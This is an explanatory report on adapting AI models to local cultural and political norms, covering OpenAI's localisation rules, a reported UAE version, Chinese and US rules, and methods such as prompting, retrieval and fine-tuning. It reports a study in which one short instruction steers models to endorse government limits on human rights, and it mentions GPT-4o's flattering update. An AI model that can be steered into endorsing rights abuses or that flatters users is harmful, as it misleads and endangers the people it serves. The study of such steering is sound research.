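OpenAI wants localised systems to reflect "cultural norms and values", but the rule is less clear about morals, because a default on family duty is neither a fact nor a matter of tone. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's charter, the Model Spec, helps a little by giving every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). The highest level is root rules, which nobody can override, and the lowest is guidelines, which a model can set aside because of context alone. Localisation may override only guidelines, so Answer X could become a local default only if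 every principle it conflicts with is a guideline.

The wording on legal restrictions has changed over time:

| Document | What localisation may not change | Legal restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Any principle above guideline level | Exempt, "except as it relates to legal compliance"; OpenAI promises more transparency when it adapts behaviour significantly |
| Localisation rule, February 2026 | The Spec's binding rules, including objectivity, and the substance or balance of facts | No exemption in the sentence itself, but ChatGPT must flag every legal omission |
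| Model Spec, October 2026 | Apparently the same as in the previous version | Apparently still exempt |

Leaving out one side of a story for legal reasons changes the balance of facts, so OpenAI can keep both promises only if legal omissions remain an exception in practice. The February sentence looks stricter than it is because it doesn't state that exception. The real improvement is the notice in each response, which is more specific than the earlier promise of transparency.

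The last row relies on Mowshowitz, who found the "red-line principles" unchanged in the October 2026 Spec. In 2025, that part of the Spec included the limit on localisation and its legal exemption. The new default on social norms and the greater weight given to applicable laws could also affect local adaptation, because norms and laws differ by country. Constantin reports that the model may take a side when asked to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

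OpenAI's bans on helping with persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation apply wherever anyone uses its models. The biggest gap is that its promises about facts and flagged omissions cover only products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In the 2025 Spec, the company only encourages other businesses, and organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles. If the daughter's ministry built its assistant on an OpenAI model and told it not to mention a scandal in state care homes, these promises would not entitle her to be told of the omission.

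### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localisation rule, a news report described a project that could test it. According to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE. The parts of the story have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
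|---|---|
| OpenAI and G42 are adapting ChatGPT to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The version is for the government's use | OpenAI officials |
| The UAE hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |

Even if the third claim is true, it describes what the UAE hoped for, not what OpenAI agreed to. The details were still under discussion in February. Albergotti also reported that the public would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted to Emirati law, and would see a notice when a restriction applied. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. A G42-backed investment company bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, so OpenAI also has a financial reason to accommodate the UAE.

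In November 2026, the emirate of Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI covering government services, energy, investment and education (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*). It also started a pilot in which AI helps check food import applications, while officials make the final decisions. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes administrative and financial uses. A senior official told Essaid that the partnership began early in the year (*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026).

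That timing is compatible with Albergotti's report, but it doesn't show that this is the same project. The agreements confirm a close relationship between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi but not the political line, which would rarely come up in software that checks food permits.

OpenAI's promises would also not cover a version for government use. If civil servants use it to draft letters, a loyal tone is much like any employer's house style. The tone becomes a problem if a ministry uses the same model to answer questions from the public, who may not know that it gives a different account from the global ChatGPT.

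### What governments require

"Local values" can mean the public's norms or the state's, and the two can differ widely, as in the UAE. Close to nine in ten residents there are foreign nationals, so a model that followed the monarchy's positions would not necessarily reflect the norms of residents, or even of citizens.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list has 12 of these, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, equality, patriotism and friendship. Most people in most countries would endorse nearly all of them. But the same article of the measures bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image, and officials decide what that covers.

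A technical document from February 2024 turned this into tests. Developers need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and customs, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test prevents developers from passing with a model that refuses everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Developers can meet these requirements without asking the public what they value.

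The United States has taken a narrower approach. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under this guidance, agencies mainly ask vendors for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers.

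The American order covers only what the government buys, so a company can still sell any legal model to everyone else, while China's measures cover all services offered to the public in mainland China. But the American order's definition of neutrality is not itself neutral, since it singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideological dogma, and many Americans would disagree. An elected president has a better claim than an unelected government to speak for the public, but his order is still not a record of the public's norms.

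Developers can do a simple check by asking whom a local change protects. They should ask for much better evidence that the public wants a change when it benefits the rulers, such as no longer discussing the ruling family's wealth, than when it benefits users, such as being more formal with older people.

### A floor of human rights

Human rights are the obvious source for a developer that wants fixed rules, because they exist to protect individuals from majorities as well as governments. In 1948, 48 of the United Nations' 58 members voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and none voted against it. A developer that relies on the Declaration doesn't have to invent a morality, and critics can hold the developer to a public text.

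The usual objection is that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights comes from particular traditions. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned that it might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Saudi Arabia was one of eight countries that abstained, partly because of the right to change one's religion.

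Defenders reply that the drafters were a more varied group than this suggests. Peng-chun Chang of China brought in Confucian ideas, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". Colonised peoples later used the Declaration against the countries that ruled them. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1990s that Asian traditions contain strong defences of tolerance and freedom, and that the officials who spoke for "Asian values" often had an interest in ignoring them. An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is right, since a prisoner has a reason to object to torture whoever wrote the ban.

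These replies are more convincing for some rights than for others. Torture has almost no open defenders, but people disagree in good faith about how far property rights go. The choice of document matters too. The Universal Declaration gives people a right to security in old age, while the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives individuals a duty to maintain their parents in case of need. A developer that took its rules from the African Charter would have some support for Answer X, although maintaining a father doesn't have to mean housing him.

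A narrow set of fixed rules could start from the rights that governments may not suspend even in an emergency under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty. These include freedom from torture and slavery, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom of thought and religion. Developers could add protection for children and a ban on helping with serious violence. Other rights would still count, but developers could allow more variation in how a model balances them.

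### How firmly models reject limits on rights

A floor in a charter is useless if the model abandons it under pressure. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested 11 models, using versions available between June and October 2025. They had GPT-4.1 write scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration. The restriction was either minor or severe, and it took place in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster:

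24 rights × 2 levels of severity × 3 situations = 144 scenarios

Machine translation into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4.1 rated from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

The language of the question made a large difference. Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The gap was widest for the old GPT-3.5, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The scenarios were the same in every language, and the models were not told to follow local norms, so the minimum standard was lower for some users only because of the language they wrote in.

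Models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They accepted restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during unrest. Accepting a restriction isn't necessarily a fault. The Universal Declaration allows some limits to protect public order and other people's rights. Evacuating a flooded town restricts freedom of movement for a good reason, so a model that scored 1 on every scenario would be giving bad advice.

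The most important result for local adaptation is that a short instruction could greatly change the models' scores. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a staunch defender either of individual rights or of "government authority and social control". In English, the average score differed between the two roles by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B had one of the lowest scores without instructions, at 2.27, but scored close to 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 in that role, although it was easier to steer in other languages than in English.

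An operator could write an instruction like that in a minute. A model that behaves well without instructions may still break its fixed rules when given some, so its developer should test those rules in every language the model supports, using instructions designed to break them.

The exact scores are less reliable, partly because GPT-4.1 both wrote the scenarios and rated the answers. Two people who rated 100 of the answers gave the same score only 56% of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Samway and colleagues also asked four people to judge 20 of the scenarios. Nine of the 11 models gave free-form answers that differed significantly from these people's judgments, mostly by accepting more restrictions, but four people are too few to set a human standard.

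### A son's question

Suppose the country with the public-services assistant bans the "promotion" of homosexuality, and 80% of people in each language community disapprove of homosexuality. A 19-year-old tells the assistant that he is attracted to men and that his parents are looking for a wife for him. He asks whether a doctor can cure him.

None of the aggregation rules would help him, so any protection has to come from a fixed rule. The Polis formula protected Community B when the two communities disagreed, but he belongs to a minority within each community. In a sample of 60 people from A and 40 from B, a disapproving answer would score 49/62 × 33/42, or about 0.62, and an accepting one 13/62 × 9/42, or about 0.04.

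Much of the answer can still be adapted to where he lives. The assistant can use local terms, and it should know what families like his tend to do and whom he could safely confide in. It can tell him accurately that most people around him disapprove. It doesn't have to lecture him about his parents' beliefs. If he is religious and wants to live by his faith's teaching, it can discuss that with him.

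The assistant should give him the same medical facts it would give anywhere else. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990, and attempts to "cure" it don't work and can do lasting harm. The assistant must not contact his parents or pass his name to the authorities. If he is in danger, it should tell him where to get help.

The law is harder to deal with. Albergotti imagines ChatGPT telling people who ask about gay rights that their request violates the law. That message would frighten the young man, and it might be wrong, since a ban on promoting something doesn't necessarily make it illegal to ask about it. OpenAI's rule only requires a notice of what kind of information is missing and why. A ministry's assistant may also keep a record of what the young man wrote, so it should warn him before he reveals more.

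If the law only requires the assistant to leave out some information, a developer can reasonably comply, have the assistant say that information is missing, and keep the safety advice. If the law requires the assistant to call the user ill or report him, the developer should refuse, even if this means losing the contract. The user might then end up with a worse local model, but that doesn't justify building one that harms him.

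Many citizens will see this as foreign interference, and they have a point. Parents whose taxes pay for the assistant will find it doesn't support them against their son. But they can still hold their norm, teach it and argue for it. They only lose the assistant's help in enforcing it on someone it would seriously harm.

### What one worldwide default costs

If local adaptation is this risky, a developer might prefer to offer every country the same model. One drawback is that people everywhere would get similar answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models leaned towards much the same values in English, while people varied far more. If millions of people in different countries use similar drafts for their condolence letters, local ways of writing them could fade, and later models would then learn from text with fewer examples of those local styles. This is plausible, though nobody has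 measured how fast it might happen with letters.

Mistakes also spread further when every country has the same default. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users affected people everywhere at once. If countries instead had different defaults on, for example, the care of elderly parents, people could compare the results and learn from them.

The other drawback of a worldwide default on a contested moral question is the power it gives one company. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that training models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it wants to avoid. A worldwide default comes close to that, particularly for users who never change it. Most societies can't easily avoid this by building their own model because, as OpenAI itself points out, only a small number of countries can develop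 the most advanced ones.

A single default can also extend one government's requirements to users in other countries. If an American developer changes its only model to satisfy federal buyers, the daughter gets the changed model too. A Chinese developer has the same effect abroad when it trains a model to pass China's refusal tests and then releases it for anyone to download.

Offering local versions of a model makes it less uniform across countries, but the company keeps some of its power because it still decides which governments get a version and what they may change. The rules that no local version may change are a small worldwide default, which is a good reason to keep them few and public and to let people outside the company challenge them. Developers should also publish every difference between a local version and the global one, so that the people who live with the local version can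 see what their government asked for.

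## Building local norms into a model

A developer can change a model's answers by adding one sentence to its instructions, or it can spend months training a new model. Between these extremes, it can give the model local documents to consult or continue training someone else's model. The more expensive methods give a developer more control, but they don't always bring the answers closer to what local people think.

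### Naming the country

The easiest method is a country prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person from a named country would, or to answer for people from that country. The ministry behind the public-services assistant could write one in a minute, without collecting any data.

The wording makes a large difference. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models. They covered 13 countries and tried four kinds of prompt:

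- **Language only:** the question in the local language, with no country named
- **User's country:** the question plus a statement such as "I am from Kenya"
- **Role-play:** an instruction to answer as if the model were from the country
- **Prediction:** a request to predict how someone from the country would answer

They then checked whether each prompt brought the model's answers closer to those of the people surveyed. The baseline was always the model's answer in English with no country named. Suppose 70% of a country answers yes to a question and 30% answers no. An answer of no is 0.7 away from the public, and an answer of yes is 0.3 away, so a prompt that changes the model's answer from no to yes scores 0.4. A negative score means the prompt moved the model further away.

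| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The models started between 0.31 and 0.37 away from the public, so even the best prompts removed only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gave a single answer per prompt, which can't match a public whose members disagree.

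Prompts also changed the answers much more than they improved them. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction moved its answers by 0.261 on average but brought them only 0.073 closer to the public's. Gemini's top score covers fewer questions than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic.

In real conversations, a country usually comes up because the user mentions it, and this kind of prompt had little effect. A model may be able to predict what most Egyptians would say about a daughter's duty but not use that knowledge when an Egyptian daughter asks for advice. An operator could tell the model to make that prediction before giving advice. Wedgwood and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, so their results don't show whether this would help.

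The improvements were largest for countries whose views differ most obviously from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prediction prompt brought GPT-5.4 only 0.010 to 0.025 closer, and it moved Qwen further away from all three. The models did best on religion and worst on subjects such as trust in institutions. For example, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Country prompts therefore seem to bring out the differences that people write about most, and are less reliable for distinguishing similar countries.

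### Changing the language

In the same study, asking in the local language changed the models' answers, but only Gemini's moved closer to the public's. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) directly compared asking in a local language with naming a culture in the prompt. They gave 10 models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with and without a named culture.

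Naming the culture in the prompt helped more than changing the prompt's language. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Whatever the prompt, the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Translation lets users read the answers, but a ministry shouldn't expect it to change the norms behind them.

### What the training data leaves out

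A prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere's research lab examined what models have the chance to learn. They used a language model to label 5.6 million texts. About half came from public training datasets, and the rest were conversations chatbot users had shared. The labels recorded whether a text had cultural content, such as a local custom, a holiday or a value judgment, and which place it was about.

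| Training stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Example answers | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Preferences between answers | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Raw text has a much larger cultural share than the data used in later stages of training. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers published in August, describes a steady narrowing of cultural diversity, although the preference data has a larger cultural share than the example answers. One reason for the overall drop is that developers use post-training to improve technical skills. Mathematics makes up 42% of the example answers that Sahu and colleagues labelled and 89% of the reasoning data. The cultural share also fell within subjects, from 88% of the raw text on humanities and arts to 49% of the example answers.

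The true decline is probably smaller than the measured one. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long page has more room for a cultural reference. The labels are also rough. When three people labelled the same items, their agreement on cultural content ranged across languages from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

Most of the cultural content was facts or references to things like food and holidays. This may help explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on norms. Some places hardly appear. Only one African country was among the 50 most common locations in the cultural part of the raw text. Adding languages brought in more places but didn't keep raising the share of cultural content.

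These gaps limit prompting in two ways. If a country rarely appears in the raw text, the model learns little about it, so naming the country in a prompt doesn't help much. If the country appears there but not in post-training, the model may have learned its norms without being trained to use them in advice. The large difference between GPT-5.4's results with the prediction prompt and with the user's-country prompt fits the second explanation. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge models lose during post-training.

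### Giving the model local documents

An operator can supply some of what is missing without training the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The ministry could include in this collection its leaflets on care allowances, along with advice each language community has written about looking after parents.

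Retrieval depends on how well the search works. When the Zurich agency Liip tested the Swiss model Apertus in a city assistant, the model gave an inaccurate answer about Zurich's population, partly because the software hadn't found the most recent source, according to Ibrahim's Swissinfo article *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). A bad document can also make the model's answers worse. Arif and colleagues found that a false statement of a norm in the prompt could override what a model had learned. Retrieval therefore suits rules and facts that an agency keeps up to date better than norms that nobody has written down.

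### Training on local answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer trains a finished model further on a small amount of local material, either example answers or preferences.

With example answers, the model sees a question, and training raises the probability it gives to each successive word of a good reply. If the ministry trains on 1,000 family questions that local people have answered, the model can learn their manner as well as their conclusions. Many teams reduce the cost with LoRA, which leaves the model's original numbers alone and learns a small correction to them. For a large table of numbers W, the correction is the product of two thin tables, B and A, multiplied by a fixed number s:

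new W = W + s × B × A

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the developer trains only 320,000 numbers, about 1.3% of that total. The correction can be stored in a separate file, so the ministry could keep one for each language community and switch between them.

Training on preferences uses people's choices between answers instead. Suppose local people prefer Answer X (the daughter's duty) to Answer Z (her own choice). A common method, direct preference optimization, tries to raise this quantity:

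σ( β × [ log(new X / old X) − log(new Z / old Z) ] )

Here "old X" is the probability the model gave Answer X before training, and "new X" is the probability it gives now. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training moves the model. If training doubles the probability of X and halves that of Z, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the whole quantity rises from 0.50 to about 0.53.

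The formula registers only which answer a person chose, not why. Yao and colleagues checked how often values explain people's choices. They had GPT-5.4 read people's comments on 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects, drawn from the PRISM dataset, and classify the reasons they gave for preferring an answer. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. Even for the pairs of answers that differed most in values, only 10.4% of the comments mentioned such agreement. People don't always state their real reasons, but a developer who wants to teach norms shouldn't rely on ordinary preference data.

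### Recording the reasons

Yao and colleagues built the Re3Culture dataset in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It records people's reasons as well as their answers. Participants chose situations they considered realistic, important in their culture and distinctive of it. They ranked the values that mattered in each situation, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid.

Two Singaporeans gave almost the same answer when asked whether neighbours should press residents to keep their air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should be a personal choice, but one ranked educating people with facts first, while the other ranked people's freedom to choose first. A model trained only on their answers could not learn this difference, and could make mistakes when the two values conflict.

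Collecting such data costs more than asking people for a quick choice. Yao and colleagues paid local companies about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and quality checks.

The researchers tested whether the rankings contain useful information by having a language model judge whether each answer fitted the values its writer had ranked. The model judged that 95.3% of answers did, but only 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. The order therefore matters, though most answers would fit either order.

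### Comparing six training sources

Yao and colleagues used the people in Re3Culture to judge models trained on older data. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with LoRA on six existing sources, training a separate version for each country a source covered, which gave 22 models.

| Source | What the model learned from | Examples per country |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | The country's most common answer | 222–258 |
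| GlobalOpinionQA | The country's most common answer in two survey programmes | 271–891 |
| CultureLLM | Survey answers, with extra versions of the questions | 980–1,000 |
| CulturePark | Conversations between models playing members of cultures | 626–719 |
| CAReDiO | Questions and answers refined to be typical and distinctive | 936–2,060 |
| CARE (China and Japan only) | Model answers that people had rated highly | 1,053–1,293 |

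The researchers compared the values of these fine-tuned models, nine general-purpose models, and five regional models with the participants' own. Telling a model to play a member of the culture brought its answers on a standard value questionnaire closer to the participants' in all three groups, so fine-tuning hadn't made the prompt unnecessary. Even with the prompt, the models matched the participants much less closely than random groups of participants did.

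That human baseline is somewhat generous, because the researchers drew the random groups from the same sample they compared them with. A group containing 80% of the participants is bound to resemble the whole. A new sample would make a fairer comparison, though it would probably still beat the models.

Role-play prompts brought general-purpose models' answers closer to people's on Hofstede's questionnaire, but didn't consistently improve their answers to open-ended questions about concrete situations. The open-ended results matter more for an assistant that gives advice.

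The training sources have weaknesses that could explain part of the gap. Training on the most common survey answer teaches a model to treat a view that 51% of people hold as the only correct one. Conversations between models can repeat the models' own assumptions about a culture. The sources also differ in size, so it is hard to separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount. Re3Culture keeps each participant's answers instead of a national majority or a model's guess, but Yao and colleagues haven't yet shown that training on those answers produces better advice.

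### Filtering or labelling

Picking out the cultural examples in an ordinary training set avoids the need to collect new data, but it barely helped in one experiment. Sahu and colleagues tried it with Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. They had translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, which produced 3.1 million examples, and kept the 15% with cultural content. Training on these raised the model's score on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, by only 0.2 percentage points. This isn't very surprising, since translating an English prompt into Hindi doesn't add any information about India.

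They got better results when they kept all the examples and added labels for the type of cultural content, place, subject, task and language. They removed many of the labels at random during training so the model wouldn't depend on having them all. When they started from a version of Tiny Aya trained only on raw text, training with labels raised the NormAd score 8 points above training on the same examples without them. The model trained with labels scored 73.4%, compared with 70.8% for the finished Tiny Aya.

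The labels probably helped the model connect scattered examples about the same place or kind of norm. They can't teach it norms that aren't in the data, and its score for knowledge of everyday life in different cultures fell by 1 point.

### Side effects

Local adaptation can make a model rely on stereotypes. When Yao and colleagues told models to play people of different ages and backgrounds, the simulated people varied less than the real ones. The models were usually closer to adults under 45 than to older people. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. An assistant that used such a model to predict the widowed father's expectations might describe those of his children's generation instead.

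Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to culture. Training on the filtered cultural examples lowered Tiny Aya's score on school mathematics in several languages by 5 points and on general knowledge by 1.6. Training with labels avoided these losses, probably because the model still saw all the other examples. In the Sri Lankan project, training on local news even made one model worse at the project's own test of values.

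There is less evidence on safety. Sahu and colleagues found no change on a test of social stereotypes after training on the filtered examples, and a 6-point improvement with labels. But none of their five tests measured whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so developers should repeat their safety tests after any local training. Prompts carry a similar risk. Samway and colleagues used a short instruction to make models much more willing to accept limits on human rights.

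### Whether a government should build its own model

A ministry that fine-tunes a model still depends on whoever built it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) gives governments a framework for deciding whether that dependence is acceptable. Some of the researchers led work on Apertus or on SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, so they know well what it costs to build a model, but they aren't neutral about building one.

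A government can buy access to a commercial model, build its own (from scratch or by adapting an open model), or combine the two, for instance by using a commercial model with government documents. The choice depends on control, privacy and security, cost, the effect on the local economy, available staff and computing power, and fit with local language, culture and law. The best option can change over time, so a government might buy now and build later. Small early projects keep that possibility open, because people learn to train models largely by doing it.

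The cost of the final training run understates the total cost of building a model, since experiments and failed attempts can raise the computing needed to between 1.2 and 4 times as much. A national model also has little influence if people prefer to use ChatGPT. Nor does building a system guarantee that it will be reliable. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot, then shut it down because it gave unreliable advice.

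For governments with limited money or expertise, Lu and colleagues recommend adapting an open model. Their figures show how much cheaper this is. They measure computing in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour:

| | Apertus 70B | SEA-LION v3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | From scratch | Meta's Llama |
| Training text | About 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 200 billion more tokens, then 16.8 million example answers |
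| Computing | About 6 million GPU hours | About 76,000 GPU hours |

Apertus needed almost 80 times as much computing as SEA-LION, although the two teams used slightly different chips. SEA-LION needed so much less because Meta had already done the original training, which took over 6 million GPU hours for a Llama model of the same size. A smaller SEA-LION model with 9 billion parameters took 1,350 GPU hours, or about a week on eight chips.

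### Apertus after a year

The developers of Apertus trained it on more than 4,000 chips. SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the cost of the electricity alone at over a million Swiss francs. It adds that the project trains specialists and gives students rare experience with a modern model.

Ibrahim reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Download counts are a poor measure of use, but the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino has decided to switch to Apertus for translating administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and needs strong data protection.

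The original 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus remains well behind open models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, estimated that at launch it was about two years behind the best American models. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* describes the agency's use of it in ZüriCityGPT, the Zurich assistant, since September 2025. Liip found Apertus 1.5 more useful and more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But the agency told Ibrahim that it was still worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer faithful to the sources, and that Liip hadn't used it for clients.

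The users Ibrahim interviewed chose Apertus for its languages, openness and data protection, not for Swiss advice on personal questions. The developers trained it on the Swiss AI Charter, but they haven't measured how much this changed its answers.

### GPT-NL and its testers

The Netherlands has also built a model, GPT-NL, from scratch with €13.5 million in public money. The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides IT for Dutch education and research, trained it on lawfully obtained data. TNO's *GPT-NL* describes a Content Board through which data providers and rights holders have a say in the model's future. They also receive part of the revenue. The board gives data suppliers more influence than most developers do, but it does not represent everyone who will read the model's answers.

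Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that five organisations began testing an early version of GPT-NL in late February 2026, and that the project planned to have ten testing it by spring. According to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), the first customers ran the model on local computers to find out where it was useful.

The trial most relevant to the public involves Gem, an assistant that answers questions about municipal services. HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026) lists the first testers as TNO, 27 municipalities and ICTU, which runs IT projects for Dutch public bodies. Gem serves about 2.8 million residents but had not used generative AI before. The partners hoped GPT-NL would let it handle more subjects at lower cost, and ICTU expected to share results after the summer of 2026.

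The named testers are all organisations. They can check whether an answer about passports is correct, and may pass on residents' complaints. To learn whether the model also suits local norms, they will have to ask residents directly.

TNO lists the project's values as trustworthy, transparent, reciprocal and sovereign. These mostly describe how the developers treat data and who controls the model, so a model can meet all four and still give the daughter an answer that few Dutch families would recognise.

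### Why SEA-LION stopped building from scratch

AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 because it wanted to learn how to build language models and because the licence of Meta's first Llama model prohibited commercial use. By the second version, better open models with looser licences were available, and the leading developers were training on far more data than the team could legally obtain. The team therefore trained existing models further on Southeast Asian text, especially in poorly covered languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. For the fourth version, it reduced the model's size from 70 to 27 billion parameters because users in the region wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

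Adapting a model still required local work. Lu and colleagues report that the team had to interview people about subjects such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers, because the information wasn't online. Text written by models was cheaper, but people had to check it. The team also needed new tests, since nobody had made good ones for Lao or Khmer. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped create the data and train versions for their countries.

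AI Singapore has since adapted Apertus too. It chose the model partly because the developers disclose its training data, which lets researchers check what the model had learned before they changed it.

### Whether national models express local values better

Governments often justify a national model by saying that it will reflect local values. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three locally focused models on the same survey questions: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. These are the improvements when the researchers asked each model to predict local people's answers:

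| People surveyed | Local model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | Jais: −0.022 | 0.036 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Russia | YandexGPT: 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| India | Airavata: 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.093 | 0.108 |

The local models improved least in all three cases, but they did better with some other prompts. YandexGPT slightly beat GPT-5.4 and Qwen when it played a Russian, and Airavata beat GPT-5.4 when the user claimed to be Indian.

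However, the scores measure how far each model moved from its own starting point, so a local model that already matched local views would have little room to improve. The results show that large general-purpose models respond better to a request for a prediction, but not that they end up closer to local people's views. The local models are also much smaller (Jais and YandexGPT have 8 billion parameters each), so their size may matter more than their origin.

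Other measurements don't show a clear advantage either. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found very similar patterns in all 10 of their models, wherever the models came from. In South Korea, Naver's HyperCLOVA X matched public opinion less well than Google's PaLM-2, although it knew more about the country. The regional models that Yao and colleagues tested, including a version of SEA-LION, were also far from local people's values. But Negru and colleagues found that American and Chinese models each reflected the values of their home country.

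The case for a national model is therefore stronger on language and control than on values. Lu and colleagues note that Malaysia's ILMU beats global models on tests in Malay. An owner can also keep a model unchanged. Commercial providers often replace theirs within a year, and a country prompt that worked on the old version may work differently on the new one. But a ministry that only wants better advice for the daughter should first test prompts and local documents, then pay for fine-tuning if those fail.

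### Methods compared

| Method | Cost | Data needed | Measured effect on norms or values | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-language prompt | Almost nothing | A translation | Little or none on average; sometimes negative | The operator, until the developer changes the model |
| Country prompt | Almost nothing | The country's name | Removes up to about a fifth of the gap with survey answers; can make similar countries worse | The operator, until the developer changes the model |
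| Local documents | Low, but needs upkeep | Accurate, current texts | Depends on the documents; a false one can override correct knowledge | Whoever chooses the documents, within the model's limits |
| Fine-tuning | Moderate; good human data is often the main expense | Hundreds to millions of examples | From almost nothing to 8 points on a test of norms; a large gap with people remains | Whoever trains and runs the adapted model |
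| Further training on regional text, then fine-tuning | About 76,000 GPU hours for SEA-LION v3 70B | Billions of words and millions of example answers | No clear advantage over general-purpose models | The team that adapts the model, though it inherits the original's leanings |
| Building from scratch | About 6 million GPU hours for Apertus; €13.5 million for GPT-NL | Trillions of words for a model like Apertus | Not measured for the Swiss AI Charter | The builder, including the choice of all training data |

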